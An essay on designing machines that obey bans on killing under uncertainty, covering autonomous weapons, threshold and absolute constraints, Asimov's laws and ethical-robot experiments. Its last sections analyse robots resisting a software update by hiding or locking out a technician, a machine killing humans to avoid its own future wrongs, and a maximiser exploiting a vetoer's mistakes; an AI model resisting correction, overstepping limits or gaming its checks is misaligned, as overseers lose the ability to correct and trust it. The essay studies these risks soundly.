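Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons without claiming that the weapons will never kill the wrong person. They borrow an idea from engineering. Nobody builds a bridge to withstand every possible flood, because the money would do more good elsewhere. If a bridge meets the required standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be.

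They think an autonomous weapon's tolerance level might permit it to kill, for example, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. If the regulators had set the right standard, the engineers had met it and the commanders had used the weapon properly, nobody would be to blame for those deaths, though they would still be tragic and someone might owe compensation.

This is partly an answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that nobody could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He reasons that the designers could not predict what it would do, the commander did not control it, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Simpson and Müller compare such weapons to child soldiers. A commander who gives a child a gun is clearly responsible if the child kills someone, even though the child may not be fully responsible.

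The tolerance level is acceptable only if the weapons expose noncombatants to less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and that risk is as low as technology allows. If it is possible to build robots that cause no such deaths, armies must build them.

Simpson and Müller explain why a lower total number of deaths is not enough with an example adapted from James Lenman. Suppose each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which amounts to 40 expected deaths. A government can choose among these policies:

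| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people's risk falls to 1 in 19 million; 1 million people's risk rises to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people face no risk; the other 10 million people's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it benefits the others by making a million people five times as likely to die. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, since the soldiers who stay at home face no risk and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from human soldiers. An equal reduction, as in H, would be fairer, but they argue that this is not possible with the technology.

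The town in which robots shoot men who resemble earlier attackers fails this test, because its policy makes those men less safe, just as F makes its unlucky million less safe. So the argument for tolerating some mistakes applies to errors in a practice that aims at people who are liable to be attacked, and does not justify killing people because of their statistical risk.

Robots that kill fewer civilians per fighter than human soldiers do can still put civilians at greater risk. Suppose robots kill one civilian for every 100 fighters and human soldiers kill one for every 50. If the more effective robots kill 10,000 fighters, 100 civilians die. If the human army would have killed only 3,000 fighters, 60 civilians would have died, so the robots would fail the first condition.

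A government could also start a war because robots made it easier to wage. Civilians would then be worse off than if there had been no war, even if the robots harmed fewer of them than soldiers would have. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious. They claim only that their conditions are necessary for using such weapons, not that meeting them is enough.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 100 goes wrong would take about 300 independent, realistic trials, even if the weapon made no mistakes in any of them. The results could become obsolete if the enemy then changed uniforms or tactics.

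### What governments require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. Its 2023 text, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including supervised defences against incoming attacks. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must keep to the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from the operator.

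Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its working draft would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest, including limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but governments decide by consensus under the convention, so any one of them can block a new treaty there.

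Neither the 2023 directive nor the UN draft sets a minimum probability that a target is legitimate or a maximum rate of wrongful killing. Anyone who built Arkin's governor under these rules would still have to choose *τ*.

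## A machine that may never kill: how much risk may it take?

A designer who doesn't want to choose a number like *τ* might instead give the machine an absolute ban on killing innocent people, however many lives a killing would save. The ban is easy to apply when it is certain who is innocent and what the machine's acts will do, but both are usually uncertain. A grocery delivery robot might run over a child, and even if it stays in the warehouse, a faulty battery might start a fire.

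Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways of applying an absolute ban to acts that might break it. The ban could cover any chance of killing an innocent person, only a certainty of doing so, or any chance above a threshold. He argues that all three have problems.

### Any risk, or only a certainty

If the ban covers every risk of killing, however small, the machine can do nothing. In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Huemer concludes that under such a ban nobody could go near anybody else.

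In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) explains why a ban on killing can't be expressed by giving the killing of an innocent person infinitely negative value. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing one would then also have infinitely negative value, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite, so a careful delivery would get the same score as a deliberate murder. The designer could instead make the machine minimise its risk of killing first, and consider other goods only to break ties. The machine would then not deliver insulin to a diabetic if leaving the warehouse raised the risk of running somebody over by one in a billion.

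A ban that applies only when a machine is certain it would kill an innocent person has the opposite fault. No sensor gives complete certainty, so the ban would never apply. A robot that was 99.9% sure a man was innocent would still be allowed to kill him if the benefit were large enough.

Limiting the ban to intentional killing deals with road accidents, since a delivery robot doesn't aim at anybody. It doesn't settle the case of the security robot, which aims at the man outside the building without knowing whether he is innocent. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot claims that he never intended to harm *innocent* people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone there had been a soldier. Supporters of the ban would reject this excuse, because the pilot had good reason to believe that the people were innocent. They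 then have to say how probable someone's innocence must be before the ban protects him.

### Two shots that are each permissible

The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose the machine may not do anything with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, whatever the benefit, but may take smaller risks for a good enough reason. Unlike the threshold for police shootings, this one cannot loosen when more people are in danger, because the ban would then no longer be absolute.

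Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that such thresholds lead to paradox. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may or may not be acting deliberately. The paradox arises when there are two such decisions.

Suppose two men at opposite ends of a station each raise what looks like a rifle towards a separate group of ten people. The robot's software estimates a 4% chance that each man is innocent, and the two chances are independent. The risk from each shot is below the threshold, whether or not the robot fires the other. But the chance that both men are attackers is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. If the robot shoots both, it has a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is above the threshold, so it may defend either group but not both.

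Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle. If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, it should be right to do both. The principle wouldn't apply to a bomb that you could defuse by cutting either of two wires but would set off by cutting both, because cutting one wire is right only if you leave the other alone. The two shots at the station don't interfere with each other in this way.

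### Thousands of acts, and a fleet of machines

One reply is to judge each act by itself, so that the robot may shoot both men despite the combined risk of 7.84%. This is reasonable for two shots. But if a fleet of robots fires a thousand shots, each with a 4% chance of hitting an innocent person, it will kill about 40 innocent people, and it will almost certainly kill at least one.

Judging each act separately would also let a machine divide a killing into a series of small risks. If it may expose an innocent man to a 4% chance of death, it may do so again a moment later. After 25 such acts, the chance that he is dead is 64%, and after 100 it is 98%.

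Another reply is to apply the threshold to the whole plan, so that the robot may not fire the second shot once it has fired the first. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any system of criminal courts in a large country. Suppose courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was below one in 20,000, a thousandth of a 5% threshold. If they convicted a million defendants who were each just under that limit, about 50 would be innocent.

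Self-driving cars would be in the same position. If they were as dangerous as the average American driver, a fleet of about 570 would reach its 5% risk limit in a year, and every car would then have to stop.

Someone would also have to decide whose acts belong to the plan. Huemer points out that a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while the juror beside her would need to be only 95% sure. The decision is harder when a machine has copies. If each robot has its own allowance of risk, the owner can renew the allowance by replacing the robot with an identical one. If the whole fleet shares an allowance, a robot may have to let a gunman fire into a crowd because another robot already took a risk in a different city.

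It is also unclear what a robot should do when it learns how its earlier acts turned out. If the first man at the station really was an attacker, the chance that the two shots kill an innocent person falls back to 4%, and the robot may fire again. If he was an actor with a replica, every plan open to the robot now includes a wrongful killing, even doing nothing more, so the threshold gives it no guidance.

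Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) offer a better defence of the threshold in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They argue that the paradox disappears if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each man at the station can object only to the shot aimed at him, and there is a 4% chance that he is innocent. Nobody can object to the combined 7.84% risk, because no one person bears it.

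Huemer tests a view of this kind by imagining a war in which the ban applies to any act that exposes an individual to more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. A soldier can end the war, saving many more lives than he takes, by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. The ban rules out shooting the brother but allows the missile strike, because each civilian in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

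A defender could require the machine to assess the risk again after the computer has chosen a city, when everyone there is almost certain to die. Frick's demand that each stage of a procedure be justifiable to every person would have the same effect. This resolves the missile case, but it does not protect the 40 innocent people whom the fleet shoots, since each of them looked 96% likely to be an attacker. On the individual view, the ban sets a standard of evidence for each killing but does not limit how many innocent people die. Many people accept this in criminal courts, though courts can release a prisoner when they discover a mistake.

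### Removing the worst options first

Some philosophers would let an agent ignore any sufficiently improbable outcome. Barrington shows that this can give arbitrary results. In the example, two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he may not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 civilians in one and 101 in the other. Each outcome has a 0.2% chance, so she ignores both and fires.

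Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, takes every probability into account. Each possible outcome of an act gets a *duty value*, a number for how well the agent would fulfil its duties in that outcome. The act's expected duty value is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The agent rules out every act whose expected duty value is below a fixed minimum. It then chooses the remaining act with the highest overall expected value, which includes ordinary benefits such as getting to work.

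In one of Barrington's examples, killing someone has a duty value of −100 and the minimum expected duty value is −5. The agent may take up to a 5% chance of killing one person, or a 0.5% chance of killing ten. Both missile tests have an expected duty value of 0.004 × 100 × −100 = −40, so neither commander may fire. In effect, the filter limits the agent to 0.05 expected deaths, counting only wrongful deaths that the agent itself causes.

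There is a 30% chance that the man outside the building is about to kill five people. Shooting him therefore has a 70% chance of killing an innocent man, which by these figures gives it an expected duty value of −70, so the filter removes it. Waiting scores 0 because the robot kills nobody. The robot has to wait, and it would still have to wait if 5,000 people were in danger.

This result assumes that deaths the robot merely allows have no duty value. If allowing an innocent person to die also counts as −100, waiting scores 0.3 × 5 × −100 = −150, and the filter removes both options. Barrington leaves open what an agent should do in such cases. If the robot simply chose the act with the higher score, it would shoot because shooting leads to fewer expected innocent deaths (0.7 against 1.5), and the ban would no longer be absolute.

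A designer could instead count the five lives as a benefit of shooting. As Barrington acknowledges, an equally important duty to save lives could make a killing permissible if it saved enough people. If each life saved counts as +100, shooting scores −70 + 150 = +80. Shooting and waiting then both pass the filter, and the robot shoots because shooting has the higher expected value. If each life saved counts as only +10, shooting scores −55 and the robot waits, but it may shoot once 22 people are in danger.

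The duty to save lives can also rank below the duty not to kill. The robot then first checks whether each option involves killing, and rejects shooting before it considers the five people.

| What has duty value | Shoot | Wait | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing an innocent person (−100) | −70 | 0 | Wait |
| Killing or allowing an innocent death (−100 each) | −70 | −150 | Neither option passes |
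| Killing (−100) and saving a life (+100) | +80 | 0 | Shoot |
| Killing (−100) and saving a life (+10) | −55 | 0 | Wait |
| Killing (−100), with a lower-ranking duty to save lives | −70 at the first filter | 0 at the first filter | Wait |

In both the second and third rows, shooting scores 80 points higher than waiting. But the robot has no permissible option in one row and a clear instruction to shoot in the other, only because the designer recorded the same five lives as a loss in the first case and a gain in the second.

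Filtering also leaves a way around the ban. The robot may not shoot a man who has a 70% chance of being innocent, but it may toss four coins and shoot him if they all come up heads, because that plan has about a 4.4% chance of killing an innocent man. If enough people are in danger, tossing the coins has a better expected value than waiting, so the robot should toss them. If they don't all come up heads, it could toss them again. Barrington admits that randomising like this seems to go against the spirit of an absolute ban, and that it is hard to see how any theory that permits small risks could prevent it.

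### Training a machine to obey the ban

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) applies a simplified version of the theory to machines. The machine rounds each act's expected duty value ("deontic weight" in the paper) to the nearest multiple of some number, and uses expected value only to break ties. If it rounds to the nearest ten, a 4% risk of killing someone becomes zero, so ordinary benefits can justify it. Shooting the man outside the building still scores −70. Rounding also lets the machine choose between two bad options. If deaths it allows count as much as killings, it shoots, because shooting scores −70 and not shooting scores −150.

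The paper includes no experiments. Its main formal result is that such a machine cannot be described as maximising expected value, because it breaks the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you ought to do something supposing an event occurs, and you also ought to do it supposing the event doesn't occur, then you ought to do it.

The proof imagines a man, Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill, no duty to save lives, and permission to take a 1% risk of killing. He is pointing a revolver at a woman, Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the gun would fire, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. Ronnie must not pull it in that case, because that would be a certain killing. If the gun would not fire, nobody will die either way, and he has no reason to frighten her by pulling the trigger. But since he doesn't know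 whether it would fire, his 1% risk of killing her counts as zero, and he ought to pull the trigger to prevent the other deaths.

Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this, because Ronnie's uncertainty lifts the ban without removing the benefit. Other cases do show that an option can be right even when it is certain not to be the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor who can give a patient a drug that will partly cure his skin complaint. She also has two other drugs, one that would cure him completely and one that would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should choose the partial cure.

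But the doctor would be glad to find out which drug is the cure, while Ronnie has a reason not to find out whether the gun would fire. Suppose 1,000 other people are at risk. If a robot in his place inspects the gun, it will not pull the trigger whatever it sees, so there is a 1% chance that 1,000 people will die, or ten expected deaths. If it pulls the trigger without looking, there are only 0.01 expected deaths. An armed robot should not have a reason to avoid checking whether it is about to kill someone.

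Barrington proposes two ways to train such a machine by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. The first is to penalise risk as well as bad results. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the machine would be penalised for prescribing it even if the drug cured the patient's headache. The developers would therefore need a good estimate of the risk, because they could not decide whether to give a reward from the result alone.

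The second is to train two modules. A maximiser proposes whatever it expects to earn the most reward, and a vetoer blocks proposals that are too risky. Because the maximiser can act only with the vetoer's approval, it should learn to stop proposing acts the vetoer will block. But it may also learn to propose acts whose risks the vetoer underestimates. If it searches through thousands of plans, the ones that pass will include a disproportionate number of the vetoer's mistakes, just as a list of people with the highest danger estimates includes many whose estimates are too high.

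Some AI researchers argue that an advanced system would learn to maximise expected value anyway, because it would lose reward by breaking principles like the sure-thing principle. Barrington replies that this is false under either training method, because the machine would lose reward by taking the forbidden risk. This reply depends on the penalties and vetoes still working. Barrington accepts that a system would look for loopholes in its duties, so people would have to specify the duties precisely and train the system to follow them properly.

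The best reason for the ban is that a machine that tries to break it is probably faulty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that we would want a machine to kill millions of innocent people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a fault would make it try. If it tries, a fault is about a thousand times as likely as a good reason. The argument is much weaker for shooting a man who has a 30% chance of being an attacker, because people also disagree about cases like that.

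D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, is more sceptical about adding absolute bans to AI systems. He does not discuss *Absolutist AI*, but he considers the requirements that Barrington's thesis sets for a theory of this kind, and he thinks no theory has yet won wide acceptance or avoided problem cases. One of his worries is that a simple threshold gives a machine no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts. If it has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, it must be able to tell which is worse, and rounding would let it do so.

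### Do distant deaths stop the machine again?

Even a ban that allows risks of killing below a threshold may stop the machine from acting if the machine counts the distant effects of its acts. A delivery, like helping an old woman across the road, may change who is born in later generations, and so lead to some fatal accidents and prevent others. Greaves would ignore such unforeseeable effects.

In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that people who believe in constraints cannot do the same. They imagine enchanted dice that pay you a dollar per roll, but also save someone's life on a low total and kill someone on a high one. On standard views about constraints, you should not roll, because a chance of saving one person does not make up for a chance of killing another. MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is much the same, except that it may eventually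 cause and prevent hundreds or thousands of deaths.

Someone who stays at home doesn't prevent distant deaths either, but merely allows them, and most people who believe in constraints think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. There is no matching reason to bring about the distant benefits oneself. If you have a vial of medicine that could save one person, but somebody else could use it to save five, you should let them use it. So it seems that everyone should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge the constraints.

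The paralysis argument also applies to Filtered Maximization. Suppose a delivery will eventually lead to 100 distant deaths and prevent 100 others. If the first 100 count as killings and saving lives has no duty value, the delivery scores −10,000 and staying in the warehouse scores 0.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the reply that the robot doesn't kill anyone if the deaths come about through other people's free choices. McMahan's example of the dishonest official supports them, since the official shares responsibility for torture that others carry out. MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to aim at improving the very long-term future, where the benefits could be large enough to justify the harms. In practice this morality is highly demanding, and it would be strange to require it of a robot that delivers groceries.

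The philosopher Charlotte Unruh gave a simpler reply in 2023. She argues that if an act raises nobody's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it, other things being equal. The delivery may lead to distant deaths, but nobody has reason to think it makes any particular future person less safe. The constraint therefore has no extra force against those deaths, and the robot can deliver the groceries. D'Alessandro thinks she is right.

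Unruh's principle still protects the people whom the robot foreseeably endangers. The delivery slightly raises the risk to a child on the pavement, so the robot still needs a rule for small risks. Shooting the man outside the building makes his death certain, so the principle does not weaken the constraint against shooting him.

However, a machine that killed people at random for their organs might lower everyone's risk of death beforehand. Under Unruh's principle, its killings would then seem no worse than deaths from organ failure. She could answer that other things are not equal, because the machine uses its victims' bodies. MacAskill and Mogensen had also found unconvincing a related defence, that distant harms are justified if everyone's prospects beforehand are at least as good.

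D'Alessandro warns that a machine that accepted the paralysis argument might kill everyone instead of doing nothing. This could happen if it believed that creating people harms them, expected humans to use it later to help create vast numbers of new beings, and had a duty to minimise the number of wrongs it commits over its whole existence. Killing everyone now would stop them from using it that way. A designer could try to avoid this by making the ban apply to what the machine does now, even if breaking it once would prevent the machine from breaking it more often later.

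### A ban that gives way

Huemer recommends replacing absolute bans with a moderate one, which a large enough benefit can override. If killing an innocent person for certain counts as much as *W* deaths that the machine allows, a 4% chance of killing one counts as much as 0.04 × *W* such deaths. A moderate ban can still be strict, because the designer can set *W* as high as they like.

This solves the problem of the two men at the station. If *W* is 100, each shot counts as 4 deaths and is expected to prevent 9.6, so the robot may fire either one. Together they count as 8 deaths and are expected to prevent 19.2, so it may fire both. The robot doesn't need to know what other robots in its fleet did that morning, and it gains nothing by dividing a killing into 25 small risks if it counts them all.

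With the same *W*, shooting the man outside the building counts as 70 deaths and prevents 1.5, so the robot has to wait. It could shoot him if at least 234 people were in danger, or at least 2,334 if *W* were 1,000. The robot is again comparing expected deaths, but each innocent person it kills counts as much as *W* other deaths.

The exception therefore brings back the problem of tiny chances of enormous harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, so with *W* at 100, the machine could kill someone it knew to be innocent to remove that chance. Whoever supplies the estimates can also override the ban. If sinking a boat really saved 25,000 people, the military could sink one with three innocent people aboard at any *W* up to 8,333.

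A different kind of moderate ban holds completely until the number of lives at stake reaches a limit. From that point, only the consequences matter. D'Alessandro calls this threshold deontology. If the limit is 1,000 lives, the machine may not kill one innocent person to save 999, but the rule taken literally allows it to kill 999 innocent people to save 1,000.

The designer also has to decide what counts as 1,000 lives being at stake. If expected deaths count towards the limit, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths would reach it. The designer could instead require at least a 90% chance that 1,000 people will die, but then the result may depend on how the software divides up the possibilities, as it did for Boris and Doris. A 95% chance of one deadly explosion would lift the ban, but if the software listed it as two possible explosions in different places, each with a 47.5% chance,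 neither would lift the ban alone.

An absolute ban might still be the best rule for a machine that often makes mistakes. Suppose that once in every million decisions, killing one innocent person would save 1,000 others. The software recognises every such emergency, but it also reports a false emergency once in every 10,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, a machine with an exception for emergencies would kill about 101 innocent people, 100 of them because of false reports, and save 1,000. A designer who wanted to minimise expected deaths would include the exception. If false reports were ten times as common, the machine would kill about 1,001 people to save 1,000, and the same designer would choose the absolute ban.

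## Rules against killing and rules to prevent killing, from Asimov to current AI models

A machine that obeys a ban on killing may still stand by while somebody else kills. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his science-fiction story "Runaround" (1942), forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The law constrains the robot's own acts and also gives it a goal, to protect people from harm whatever the cause. It overrides the robot's duties to obey orders and protect itself.

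Asimov showed how much trouble the second half of the First Law could cause in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Scientists at a research station sometimes have to work in weak gamma radiation, which is safe for about half an hour. The station's robots keep rushing in to pull them out, because a worker might forget the time and stay too long. Slightly stronger radiation destroys the robots' brains, so the station loses expensive machines as well as working time. Ordering the robots to keep away doesn't help, since the First Law overrides orders.

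The second half of the law has no probability threshold, so a robot must act to prevent a one-in-a-million chance of harm just as it must act to prevent certain harm. A delivery robot forbidden to take any risk of killing could not leave its warehouse, while one required to prevent any risk of harm would have to go out and confiscate bicycles and car keys. That requirement would also override people's own choices, such as the scientists' decision to work in radiation they know about.

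The station therefore gets some robots with only the first half of the law. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, sees a loophole. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without this counting as injuring him, because it knew it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, though, the shortened law would not require the robot to catch it. A designer could close this loophole without restoring the second half by counting the whole sequence as a killing, since someone who creates a danger and then does nothing to stop it has done more than fail to rescue.

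Asimov later extended the law from individuals to humanity. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that run the world economy quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them, having calculated that humanity would be worse off without the Machines. *Robots and Empire* (1985) calls the extended rule the Zeroth Law and ranks it above the First, so a robot may harm a person to protect humanity. One robot, Giskard, allows a plot that will slowly make Earth uninhabitable because he expects it to push people to settle the galaxy. His uncertainty about whether he is right destroys him.

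With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction amounts to eight expected deaths. A robot that applied the Zeroth Law by calculating expected deaths could therefore kill someone to remove that chance. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Asimov's robot Daneel complains that a robot can estimate an injury to a person, but that humanity is an abstraction.

### Robots that step in

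Engineers have since built simple robots designed to prevent harm. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", software that simulates the robot and its surroundings. Every half-second, the software simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead and scored the danger of each to everyone involved.

In one hypothetical example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. Outcomes score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

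| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move that is least dangerous to the person. In this case, it goes right and bumps into her, which keeps her out of the hole.

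Winfield and colleagues note that their rule resembles Asimov's First Law, but the rule contains no constraint against injuring people. The robot will slightly injure someone whenever this prevents a worse injury. That is easy to accept when the person bumped is the one saved from falling, but would be much harder to accept if the robot had to knock one person into the hole to keep two others out.

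The scores also combine an outcome's severity with its likelihood, since a person who will *probably* fall gets a 10. A designer could separate the two by multiplying the score for a fall by the probability of falling. The robot would then bump into the person only if her chance of falling was above 40%, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. A robot that treated every possible fall as certain would behave like the robots at Asimov's research station.

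The researchers marked out a virtual hole 60 centimetres square in a small arena. A second robot, playing the human, could avoid collisions but could not detect the hole. A tracking system gave the first robot both robots' positions. On its own, the first robot always got past the hole safely. When the "human" drove towards the hole, the first robot left its route and got in the way, which made the other robot turn aside in every run.

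The researchers then added a second "human", the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both three times, and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). The robot had enough time to save at least one, but it would sometimes start towards one "human", detect the danger to the other, and change direction, leaving too little time to reach either.

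It recalculated the best rescue every half-second and saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. If it had instead picked one at random at the start of each run and kept going, it would have saved at least 33.

The researchers had chosen not to program a way to choose between two victims, partly because they thought ethicists should decide how to make that choice. A ban on harming people doesn't require such a choice. A robot can avoid pushing anyone into a hole, however many people are standing near it, but it may not be able to rescue them all.

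Winfield later described the robot's ethics as consequentialist in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*. He thought a robot with duty-based ethics would be much harder to build, because software can estimate consequences by simulation. Arkin's ethical governor suggests that the difference is smaller, since its prototype already checked a list of prohibitions. Predicting the effects of its actions is the harder task for either kind of robot.

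### One changed line of code

To prevent harm, a robot has to predict what will hurt people and how they will react to its help. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a robot can use the same predictions to hurt people.

They based their experiment on the shell game, a swindle in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One humanoid robot played a human choosing between two buttons, one bringing a reward and the other a penalty. A second robot, the human's assistant, knew which was which. About once a second, the assistant predicted what would happen if it did nothing, walked to either button, or pointed to either button. It gave each predicted result a score for the human, *q*ₕ, and a score for itself, *q*ₑ. Each score was higher the farther that robot ended up from the penalty button.

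The researchers then changed the single line of code that determined which score the assistant tried to maximise.

| Version | Score to maximise | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | Pointed to the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q*ₑ | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

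This was a demonstration with a few repetitions, and the assistant's software assumed that the human would follow any advice. But it shows why a goal of preventing harm can be risky if someone tampers with it. Adding a minus sign was enough to give the aggressive assistant the goal of making its user lose. Someone could also delete a ban on harming people, but the machine would then be free to harm them without having harm as its goal.

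Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shutting down any robot that failed the check. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

These experiments are at least a decade old, and later designs have added to the basic idea. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a care robot that reminds a resident to take medicine. Its software scores each possible action for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy, and physically restraining him gets the worst autonomy score. This gives the robot a reason to leave people alone, which the robots in "Little Lost Robot" lacked. If the resident acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take the medicine, the robot reports this to a care worker.

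*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies a consequence engine to robots that handle objects, and lets an estimate of risk override their decisions. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time instead of one action at a time. The software would keep a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of departures from acceptable behaviour. This might detect a machine that divided a killing into many actions that each carried a small risk, but someone would still have to set the limit for the total.

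### Why not kill one person to prevent five killings?

Suppose a faulty robot is about to kill five innocent people. It will shut down if its engineer dies, and a guard robot has no other way to stop it. The engineer is innocent too. A rule to prevent killings would require the guard robot to kill her, because one killing is fewer than five, but a rule against killing would forbid it.

The ban seems to rest on how terrible it is to kill an innocent person, yet the guard robot lets five such killings happen by obeying it. This puzzle is called the paradox of deontology, after the kind of moral theory that includes constraints. D'Alessandro credits it to a 1982 work by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A defender of the ban cannot answer this just by saying that killing is worse than letting someone die of an illness, because the five people will also be killed.

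According to D'Alessandro, the most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative, so it is not the guard robot's job to lower the world's total number of killings.

A consequentialist can reply that this only restates the ban without explaining why it should matter so much who does the killing, and that it is unlikely to matter to the five victims. D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who argues that if we deny that it is better for fewer people to break a constraint, we seem to imply that the constraint doesn't really matter. But if we agree that it is better, anyone watching the guard robot seems to have a reason to hope that it kills the engineer.

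The philosopher Frances Kamm gives another answer, based on the moral status of the victims. If the guard robot may kill the engineer to reduce the number of killings, then everyone, including the five, has the status of someone whom others may kill for that purpose. A ban on such killing gives everyone a higher status, even though more people die. Critics answer that people can also have a status as beings whom others must save, and the ban lowers this status. The five would probably accept a little less protection from being sacrificed in return for staying alive.

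Uncertainty is also a practical reason to give machines an agent-relative ban. Killing the engineer does good only if the guard robot is right about three things: the other robot is faulty, it is about to kill five people, and her death would stop it. If each is independently 55% likely, the chance that all three are true is only about 17%, and killing her would cause one death to prevent an expected 0.83. But this argument favours the ban only when the robot is quite uncertain. If each is 80% likely, killing her would prevent an expected 2.56 deaths.

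### When the future killer is the machine itself

An agent-relative ban on killing may still permit a machine to kill in order to prevent its own future killings. D'Alessandro discusses the wording "each agent should ensure that she does not kill innocent people". The word "ensure" is ambiguous because a machine could take it to mean that it should minimize the total number of people it ever kills.

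Suppose an innocent technician is about to update the guard robot's software. The update has a 30% chance of being faulty and making the robot kill five innocent people, and the robot can prevent it only by killing her. A robot that minimises the expected number of people it kills would kill her, because that number is 1.5 if she continues and one if it kills her. The numbers are the same as for the man outside the building, and the robot is applying the same expected-deaths rule but counting only its own victims.

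D'Alessandro worries about far more powerful systems, such as the machine that thinks it wrong to create people. If it aimed only to minimise its own wrongs, it would readily kill about 10¹⁰ humans to avoid helping to create 10²³ beings. If every killing and every creation counted as one wrong, it would do so even if the chance that humans would use it to help create those beings was only slightly more than one in ten trillion.

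Several philosophers, including Otsuka, defend a similar principle for people. It has some appeal because a woman who plants a bomb that will kill five people and then repents has a stronger reason than anyone else to stop it. But it is much less clear that she may throw an innocent bystander on top of the bomb to do so.

D'Alessandro gives another reading that avoids this result. The machine still tries to minimize its future wrongs, but "without committing any impermissible acts in the process". The guard robot could warn the technician about the update but could not kill her. A simpler rule would forbid it to kill an innocent person now, even to prevent later killings by itself or anyone else.

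| Rule | Kill the engineer to stop another robot killing five people? | Kill the technician to stop the robot's own five killings? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise killings by anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Minimise your own killings | No | Yes |
| Minimise your own killings without killing anyone to do so | No | No |
| Do not kill now | No | No |

The last two rules protect the technician equally well, but the third gives the robot a reason to resist the update in other ways. It might hide, or lock her out of its software. Resistance would be useful if the update were faulty, but engineers sometimes have to correct a machine that wrongly expects the correction to do harm. The fourth rule gives the robot no such reason to resist, so it is safer if people need to be able to change the software. A designer could add to it an instruction to report suspected faults.

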